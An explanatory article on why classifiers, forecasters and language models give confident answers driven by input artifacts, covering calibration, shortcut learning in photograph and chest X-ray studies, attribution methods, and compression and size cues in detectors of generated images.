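# Confident but wrong model outputs that come from the input, not the question

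## How an input can produce a confident answer to the wrong question

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as chest X-rays that do or do not show pneumonia, or recordings that are genuine or synthetic. A probabilistic forecaster gives the probability of a future event, such as a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow, or predicts a quantity, such as electricity demand, as a central value with a range around it. Both learn from past examples that people have already labeled with the answer. Language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, can do either job if a user asks the question in words.

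Most of these systems can supply a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Software may compute the score from the model's outputs, or a language model may state it in a sentence. Users tend to take a high score as a sign of strong evidence about what they asked, and often they are right. But a score can also be high because of an input artifact, which is a feature that comes from how somebody collected, processed or laid out the input rather than from the subject itself. The intended question is whatever the user wants the output to depend on, such as whether a lung is diseased. An artifact can determine the output without the intended question playing any part, and users can't tell from a score of 0.95 whether this has happened.

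### From raw scores to a probability

The last layer of a typical neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For two classes A and B with scores a and b:

probability of A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

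Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 3 for "diseased" and 1 for "healthy". Since e^3 is about 20.1 and e^1 is about 2.7, "diseased" gets a probability of 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88, and "healthy" gets the remaining 0.12. The usual confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a standard reference on the subject, uses this convention.

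The formula divides all the probability between "diseased" and "healthy", leaving none for the possibility that the file was blank or showed somebody's knee. It also uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of -7 and -9 give the same 0.88 as 3 and 1. If two very low scores meant that the image resembled neither class, that information would be lost at this step. Even a completely black image gets an answer. The network multiplies pixel values by learned weights and adds learned constants, so when every pixel is zero, the constants still produce scores, and there is no reason for those scores to be equal.

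So developers must add "the question never arrived" as a possible outcome. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes one way to do this. Training rewards a language model for returning a literal "I don't know", and a sentence in each prompt indicates how much that response is worth. The phrase is then one more answer the model can give, and it is useful only if the model has learned to give it for the right inputs.

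### Confidence far from the training data

When an input resembles nothing in the training data, a large family of networks becomes highly confident in one class instead of scoring the classes evenly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that multiplying every number in almost any input by a larger and larger factor makes the network's confidence in some class approach 1.

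A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the score with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax converts the widening gap into a probability ever closer to 1. The proof requires that no two class scores change in exactly the same way within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet.

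Temperature scaling doesn't fix this problem. It divides all the raw scores by one constant before softmax, so confidence rises more slowly but still approaches 1. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't work either, because confidence in these cases is high.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so it does not apply directly to ordinary images, and the evidence for images is experimental. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 0.949 on test photographs of the same kind, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on blurred random noise. An even split among the ten classes would give 0.1. A network trained on handwritten digits did better on noise, with an average confidence of 0.463.

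They then retrained the photograph network with a penalty for confidence on noise. Its confidence on noise dropped to 0.100, an even split across ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with different classes, its confidence stayed at 0.764. The CIFAR-100 result matters more here because an input with an artifact usually looks a lot like a normal input. For example, an X-ray with a cropped corner is much closer to other X-rays than to static.

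*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a layer to a common average and spread. It proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such step keeps the output within bounds however far the input lies from the training data. Small networks of ordinary width behaved the same way in the paper's experiments. But bounded scores can still produce confident answers. With two possible answers, a gap of 5 between their raw scores gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.993. The ReLU theorem also doesn't apply to the transformers behind current language models, because their calculations do not consist of straight-line pieces, so any claim about their confidence has to rest on tests.

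### What calibration measures

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence gets 80 of them right. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect.

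Guo and colleagues found that the deep image networks of 2017 were overconfident and that temperature scaling mostly corrected this. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested more recent image models and found them underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling still worked well on that data, cutting the calibration error of one model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images, it made the calibration of another model, EVA, worse.

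Temperature scaling fits its constant on labelled examples, and Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Training language models to give better confidence estimates has a similar limit. *CALIBER* (2026), one such method, improved calibration on two question sets unlike its training problems, but a visible gap between confidence and accuracy remained.

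### Three routes from input to unfounded confidence

**Preprocessing can remove or alter content.** Preprocessing is any change that people or software make to the data before the model receives it, including resizing, compressing, truncating, scaling and filling gaps. A two-millimetre nodule may no longer be visible in a resized scan. A contract cut to fit a length limit may lack the clause that the user asked about. The input still has the right shape, so the model returns an answer as usual.

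*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tests how language models respond when information they need is removed from the input. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks for new translations. The examples are supposed to contain everything a solver needs. In one puzzle, the Pali word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example, and two questions depend on it. The researchers deleted examples like that one and told three frontier models to abstain if the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did.

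The models also often answered the damaged puzzles correctly, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model guessed. The puzzles are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was necessary by a test that looks only at whole words, but a solver can sometimes reconstruct a missing form from related ones. Still, the user could not tell from the answer, even when it was correct, that part of the input was missing.

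Models also fail to abstain on questions other than puzzles. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues for unanswerable and underspecified questions, found that larger models abstained no better than smaller ones. On a set of medical questions called MediQ, models abstained in almost none of the cases that called for it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, though their answers did not reflect the distinction. A model may therefore answer even when it has internal information that something is missing.

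**Data collection leaves a cue that predicts the label.** The cue can be present even when the rest of the input may be intact. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses such an artifact to predict the label and fails when the artifact no longer accompanies the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned position.

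At least three features could be used to classify those training pictures correctly: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the right answer on any test that keeps the same arrangement, so such a test cannot show which one the network uses. Hospital marks on X-rays are the best-known real example. In forecasting, the cue may be leakage, which is information in the input or training data that would not be available in real use.

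Training often favours the easy cue, at least at first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on coloured digits in which colour correlated with the label. The network learned the colour almost immediately and the digit's shape only later. More data may not help, because pictures collected the same way carry the same cue.

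**The layout of the input favours an answer.** A multiple-choice question has to put some option first, and a form has to have some default wording. Suppose that a particular layout adds 2 to the raw score of option A, whatever the question is. With no evidence for either of two options, the model returns A with probability 0.88. Evidence for B worth 1 point reduces the gap to 1, but the model still returns A, at 0.73. This can happen even when the input is complete and without the model having learned any cue specific to this task. If the two options were swapped, the model would return the other answer, at 0.95, because the layout and the evidence would both favour it.

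### Random error, poor calibration and hallucination

If a model misjudges one scan in ten for no common reason, its mistakes will be spread across all hospitals, file types and question formats. Errors from these routes cluster around the truncated documents, the marked films or the option in first place, and the same artifact is likely to produce the same error again. Averaging over many cases reduces random error but not this kind.

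Poor calibration means that a model's confidence scores do not match its accuracy. Rescaling the scores can correct this, but temperature scaling never changes which class ranks highest, so it cannot restore a lost clause or make a model judge a lung instead of a mark. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated its classifiers before searching for confident mistakes, so that the search would find systematic errors rather than mistakes that looked confident only because the scores were badly scaled.

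Hallucination usually means that a language model has stated something with no support in its source or in fact. The word describes the output, regardless of its cause. An artifact in the input can cause a hallucination, as when a model describes an image that nobody attached, but a model can also invent a court case in response to a complete, clearly formatted prompt. An artifact can also determine an answer without causing a hallucination, as when a classifier gets the right diagnosis from a mark in the corner of an image.

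### A mark in 95% of the positive cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, half come from patients with a disease. A mark appears on 95% of the diseased patients' X-rays and 5% of the healthy patients', perhaps because the ward that treats the disease uses its own scanner. A model learns to answer "diseased" when the mark is present and "healthy" when it is absent. Of the 500 marked X-rays, 475 come from diseased patients, and of the 500 unmarked ones, 475 come from healthy patients. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time.

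Then it moves to a hospital where half the patients again have the disease but the mark has nothing to do with it.

| Films per 1,000 | Marked, diseased | Marked, healthy | Unmarked, diseased | Unmarked, healthy | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.95 | 950 |
| New hospital | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.95 | 500 |

The model is as confident as before but is now right only half the time, so its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.45. This is true however common the mark is in the new hospital, as long as the mark is unrelated to the disease.

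Suppose a second model judges the lung itself, is also right 95% of the time, and also attaches 0.95 confidence to each answer. In the original hospital, the two models have the same accuracy, confidence and perfect calibration, so temperature scaling would leave both unchanged. Good calibration on familiar data therefore does not show that a model answered the intended question.

Real networks are messier than this because they can combine a mark with genuine signs of disease. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays after adding a small square that accompanied the diagnosis 95% of the time. In the test images, the square was equally common among sick and healthy patients. The network's detection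 rate for sick patients differed by 91 percentage points between images with and without the square, compared with 2 points for a network trained on unaltered images. When the square accompanied the diagnosis 75% of the time in training, the difference was still 39 points.

Another network was trained on images in which a square was perfectly linked to the diagnosis. On the balanced test, it scored 0.533 for ranking sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance. It was still more confident than the network trained on clean images, which scored 0.755.

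Calibration is more informative when it is checked in several places. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe patients who are all given a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them turn out to be ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model is probably relying on something that varies between hospitals. Agreement in both places is a better sign, though a weak one by itself, because a model that returned 0.5 for every film in the example above would be perfectly calibrated in both hospitals but useless. Wald and colleagues proved a stronger result for simple linear classifiers on normally distributed data. Such a model gives no weight to unreliable features if it is calibrated across more than twice as many settings as there are unreliable features, and those settings vary enough. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and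 few hospitals would know how many unreliable features their scans contain.

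## Photographs and X-rays classified by marks in the picture

The hospital mark in the 1,000-film example was hypothetical, but researchers have found similar marks in real image collections. In a widely used set of photographs, a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice in the corner. In several sets of chest X-rays, networks meant to detect lung disease also responded to signs of where the film came from. The main studies date from 2018 to 2020. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how far to trust the tests that exposed the problem.

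### Clever Hans

A model that relies on such a cue is often called a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in early 1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated and concluded that Hans was responding to the people who questioned him. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut learning, Hans had learned to use subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

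Clever Hans's correct answers could not show whether the horse understood arithmetic, because the question and the questioner's face pointed to the same answer. Hiding the face left him only the question. The problem persists in animal research. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) describes experiments in which the same person presents the choices, watches the animal respond and records the result, and may unintentionally give the answer away.

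### The copyright notice on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of a picture by their edge patterns. It summarises the patches for the whole picture and for seven smaller areas, then gives each part of the summary a learned weight. The other was a deep neural network previously trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

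The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% on horses and the network had 81.60%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a horse above the ones that don't. The test scores gave no reason to distrust either model on this class.

To see what each model relied on, the researchers computed attribution maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the raw score for one class and works backwards through the model. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, then:

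relevance of i = sum over all j of (z_ij / total contribution to j) × relevance of j

Suppose the raw score for "horse" is 10 and three units contributed to it in the proportions 6, 3 and 1, so they receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1. If the first unit got three quarters of its value from the lower left corner of the picture and a quarter from the horse's legs, it passes 4.5 to the corner and 1.5 to the legs. The relevance of a pixel that feeds several units is the sum of what it receives from each. The relevances of all the pixels sum to the original 10, and plotting them over the picture gives the map. In a Fisher vector classifier the path from pixels to score is less direct, so the researchers spread relevance evenly over each patch, which makes the maps coarser.

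The network's maps marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector maps were strongest in the lower left corner, where the picture had a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had spotted the pattern in almost a decade.

The researchers then removed the notice from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier returned "horse". *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of the subject, uses the term "counterfactual tests" for experiments like these, which alter one factor and hold everything else constant.

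The second edit is more convincing because the car picture contained no horse, whereas removing the notice might have changed the classifier's output just by damaging that corner of the picture. Still, these are individual examples, and the notice can't explain how the classifier recognised the other four fifths of the horse pictures.

### Grouping the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to find out what else the classifier used, because there were far more maps than a person can comfortably compare. The method computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of every map. The grouping also produces a sequence of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between neighbouring values suggests that the groups are distinct.

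For horses, the analysis found four groups of maps. One centred on a horse and rider, and another on the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The remaining two centred on the copyright notice, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. So the classifier responded to horses in some pictures, but a good part of its score came from the settings in which people photograph them.

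To identify boats, the Fisher vector classifier similarly relied on water at the bottom of the picture. When the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it returned "aeroplane".

The deep network accepts only square pictures, so a preprocessing step filled out the short side by repeating the border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky at the edges, so this padding produced plain blue bands, and one group of the network's aeroplane maps centred on them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the effect of the padding.

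This artifact came from preparing the pictures, whereas the copyright notice came from collecting them. It also appeared in the model that had passed the horse test, so a good result for one class is weak evidence about the others. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network relied on the horses themselves partly because it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes related categories such as zebras and sorrel horses. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the smaller collection, and because it summarized each area of the picture separately, it could easily put weight on one corner.

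### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Unlike an attribution map, an external test doesn't require access to the inside of a model, only data from a place that supplied none of the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran such tests with 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

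The measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen film with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a good AUC even if its stated probabilities are badly wrong.

| Training films | New films from the same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
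|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, the model did significantly worse on outside films than on new films from its training source. The model trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, but it also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the puzzle is why it scored 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.733 on NIH films alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, about the same as for the models trained at each hospital separately.

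The explanation is probably that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films were labeled with it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% were. As a result, about 91.5% of the pneumonia films in the joint test set come from Mount Sinai, and about 79.8% of the others come from the NIH. If every Mount Sinai film is ranked above every NIH film, a random pair of one film with pneumonia and one without is in the right order about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital and count as half, which brings the expected AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the image, and its AUC was 0.861.

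A network could follow that rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained one to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.59% of Indiana films. Attribution maps showed a strong contribution from the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Erasing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, image processing or compression could leave traces across the whole film.

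Using X-rays from a single hospital may not solve the problem either. Another network correctly sorted all 6,254 test films from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency department films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency department patients (32.8%).

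These results show that a network can identify the source of a film, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
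|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test films. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, internal AUC rose and Indiana AUC fell. All five models were tested on the same Indiana patients, so a difference in patients cannot explain the pattern in the right-hand column. The size of the fall is uncertain, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The internal rise is based on much more data and is the stronger evidence that the models used the hospital to make predictions.

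The models' predicted probabilities were also badly miscalibrated at the other hospital, and would have misled a doctor who took them at face value. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed rates of pneumonia, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH films and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai films.

### COVID-19 films from separate sources

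In early 2020 there were few public X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers often combined positive films from one source with negative films from another. In such a collection, anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive films from a repository of figures in scientific papers and other online images with negative films from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used.

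The resulting networks performed well on new films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. This was a surprise because the positive and negative Spanish films came from the same region and research team. However, they came from two repositories, one covering a single hospital and the other several, in different periods.

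DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so network size did not seem to be the cause. Another possible explanation was that films chosen for publication might show unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

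Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the area around the shoulders. The researchers also trained networks to redraw negative films to resemble positive ones, and positive films to resemble negative ones. The redrawn films had clearer or cloudier lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the networks also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn films the opposite diagnosis, which shows that the redrawing changed most of what they relied on. Because the lungs and markers changed together, the test doesn't show how much the classifiers relied on each.

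To isolate the effect of the left-right markers, the researchers swapped them between one film from a COVID-19-positive patient and one from a negative patient, leaving the lungs unchanged. The model's log odds of COVID-19 (the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) rose by 13.85 for the negative film and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, which would raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.999.

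Any edit might affect a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these lowered the positive film's score by more than swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score by more. In another film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. These measurements come from particular films, so they cannot establish the average effect.

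Collecting images carefully can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative films, the property predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive films came from one of those three, BIMCV. The two findings need not conflict, because they combined those films with negatives from a different repository, and a check for sharpness would not detect a difference in markers.

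### Limits of maps and external tests

An attribution map shows where the contributions to a score came from, but not what the model detected there. A map that marks the lungs may reflect disease or a difference in contrast visible there. Maps are easiest to interpret when the artifact sits in one place, like a copyright notice. Zech and colleagues found hospital traces in most regions of a film, so a map of those traces could mark nearly everything and reveal little.

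The result also depends on the method. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two kinds of map on networks trained to play the video game Breakout. Their own method, relevance propagation, assigned growing relevance to the tunnels that players open at the edge of a wall of bricks, while maps based on gradients assigned them none. A gradient measures how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, whereas relevance propagation divides up the output the model gave. Neither map is wrong, but someone who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the tunnels mattered.

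External tests measure whether a model works elsewhere, which is closer to what a user wants to know, but poor results are harder to interpret. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners used on patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the Mount Sinai system counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Either difference could lower a model's AUC even if the model used no shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that the AUC could also rise if the outside films were clearer examples of the disease.

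A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass an external test if the shortcut works there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on later X-rays in any hospital. A network that detects tubes could do well everywhere and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either one at both the original and new hospitals. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both of their datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

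The most persuasive results in both cases came from deliberately changing the suspected cause, by moving a marker or fixing the rate of disease at each hospital. However, researchers can only run this kind of test if somebody already suspects the marker.

### Planted artifacts

It's hard to tell whether an attribution method is right about real images, because nobody has a complete list of what a network uses. Researchers can get around this by adding an artifact themselves. Boland and colleagues, whose experiments with a small square in chest X-rays are described above, used this approach to study where in a network a shortcut takes effect.

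The researchers attached a simple classifier to each of several intermediate layers and trained it to give the diagnosis from that layer alone. To measure confidence at each depth, they added up how far that classifier's predicted probability was from 0.5, in either direction, across the images. They report that shortcuts spread across an image affect the layers differently from shortcuts confined to one spot.

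Their remedy used a second network, trained on a small set of carefully chosen images, to guide the first. Matching the two at intermediate layers reduced reliance on the shortcut significantly more than matching them only at the end, which suggests that the shortcut had already shaped the earlier processing. The confidence measure needs careful interpretation because a classifier attached to a layer shows that the diagnosis can be read from that layer, but the rest of the network may not use the same information.

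*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of reading can mislead when the aim is to find artifacts. Researchers often look for a shortcut with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a layer's activity whether, for example, an image contains a ruler. Another common tool, the concept activation vector, finds the direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to the ruler. Success with either method does not establish that the model relies on rulers.

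To test this, Rane and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions that did not contain their planted artifact, an image of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then examined the network with test images in which the lens appeared mostly with melanoma, a skin cancer. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe nevertheless attributed more importance to the lens, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. The probe could use the network's response to melanoma as a shortcut for predicting the lens.

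The same thing happened with a planted timestamp that appeared in none of the training images. One version of the concept activation vector assigned it about 9% of the importance. With another version, the timestamp's share varied between 0.5% and 11% on similar test sets.

Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the others. It first finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of the layer's units that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes that pattern and repeats the search until a new pattern adds less than 1%. Within each pattern, the concept with the largest weight gets credit first, and each later concept gets credit only for what it adds. The diagnosis is one of the concepts, and ICON reports the variation that no concept explains as a separate share.

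ICON's estimates for the lens and the timestamp were both less than 1% in models trained without them. Across networks trained with the lens on between none and 90% of melanoma pictures, its estimate at the output rose with that share, from about zero to 43%. On simulated images where the researchers knew the right answer, ICON's error one layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output itself, an older statistical measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

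Rane and colleagues say that giving shared credit to the strongest concept is a convention. When two concepts almost always occur together, the data can't show which one the network uses. ICON also tests only the concepts on the user's list and can miss one that the network represents non-linearly.

They therefore checked its results on brain scans by other means. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The linear probe pointed to sex, body mass index and several other characteristics, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller number of scans could explain part of the drop, but the result is consistent with the network having mostly distinguished men from women.

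Another network estimated a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. The probe ranked employment status second, after age, but ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. A separate statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other leading concepts. None of the 30 concepts on the list explained the remaining 22% or so, and ICON cannot be used to determine whether it comes from real features of the brain or from an artifact missing from the list.

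## Detectors of generated images and speech that read the file

Developers who train a detector of generated images or speech usually get genuine and synthetic files from different sources, as happened with the COVID-19 X-rays. The detector can then learn to sort files by format, compression, size or trimming. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. A network that recognises cows can ignore compression because the cow is still recognisable. But a detector of generated images has to find faint traces that people can't see, and compression leaves or alters traces of that kind.

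### Compression and size in image collections

Websites mostly store photographs as JPEGs, which discard detail to save space. Researchers tend to save a generator's output as PNG, which keeps every pixel value. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six common datasets for training detectors. In all six, most or all of the real images had been JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were PNGs.

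JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, starting from the top left corner, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 3.7, rounds to 4 and is restored as 40, while a strength of 4 rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps. A decompressed photograph therefore has pattern strengths that cluster near multiples of the step sizes, a loss of fine texture and, at low quality, visible edges between blocks. Saving the photograph again as a PNG preserves these traces.

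The file also stores the step sizes in its header. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that the headers alone were enough to separate real from synthetic images in its collection of 2,000 faces. This limits what can be concluded from its system's 94.7% accuracy on those faces.

Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, a dataset that pairs photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality setting of 96, close to the maximum of 100. They trained a standard network, ResNet50, on one generator's images at a time and tested it on all eight. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, average accuracy was 53.91%, barely above chance. Almost all the errors were generated images classified as real, and the network trained on BigGAN's images classified every image as real.

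Another possible explanation for these errors is that compression destroyed the traces of generation. To test this, the researchers gave real portraits that had never been compressed to a network trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney. The network correctly classified 80.45% of the portraits as real when they were saved as PNGs, 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs contain no traces of generation to destroy, so the network must have treated compression as a sign that a photograph was real.

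Image size was another cue. Each generator produces pictures of one size, between 128 and 1,024 pixels wide depending on the generator, while the photographs vary in size. ResNet50 resizes every input to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the image was shrunk or enlarged. Networks made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated pictures in their training data.

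To equalise compression, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures to match. Accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.91% to 67.17%. To equalise size as well, they used the three generators that produce 512 × 512 pixel pictures and chose photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels. They cropped every image to 450 pixels before shrinking it. The table gives average accuracy across all eight generators for ResNet50 and a newer design called Swin-T.

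| Training pictures from | ResNet50, original data | ResNet50, equalised | Swin-T, original data | Swin-T, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Accuracy rose even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But it fell by about 7 percentage points when ResNet50 was trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, which are the same size, so the size cue had probably raised the earlier score on Wukong. The researchers also compressed the PNG test images for the equalised networks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. However, this difference should have favoured the original networks, which could still use compression as a cue.

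This is puzzling because every generator's pictures were PNGs, so the compression cue should have helped the original networks recognise pictures from unfamiliar generators. Grommelt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that generators trained on JPEGs imitate compression traces and that the networks had learned to tell real traces from one generator's imitation.

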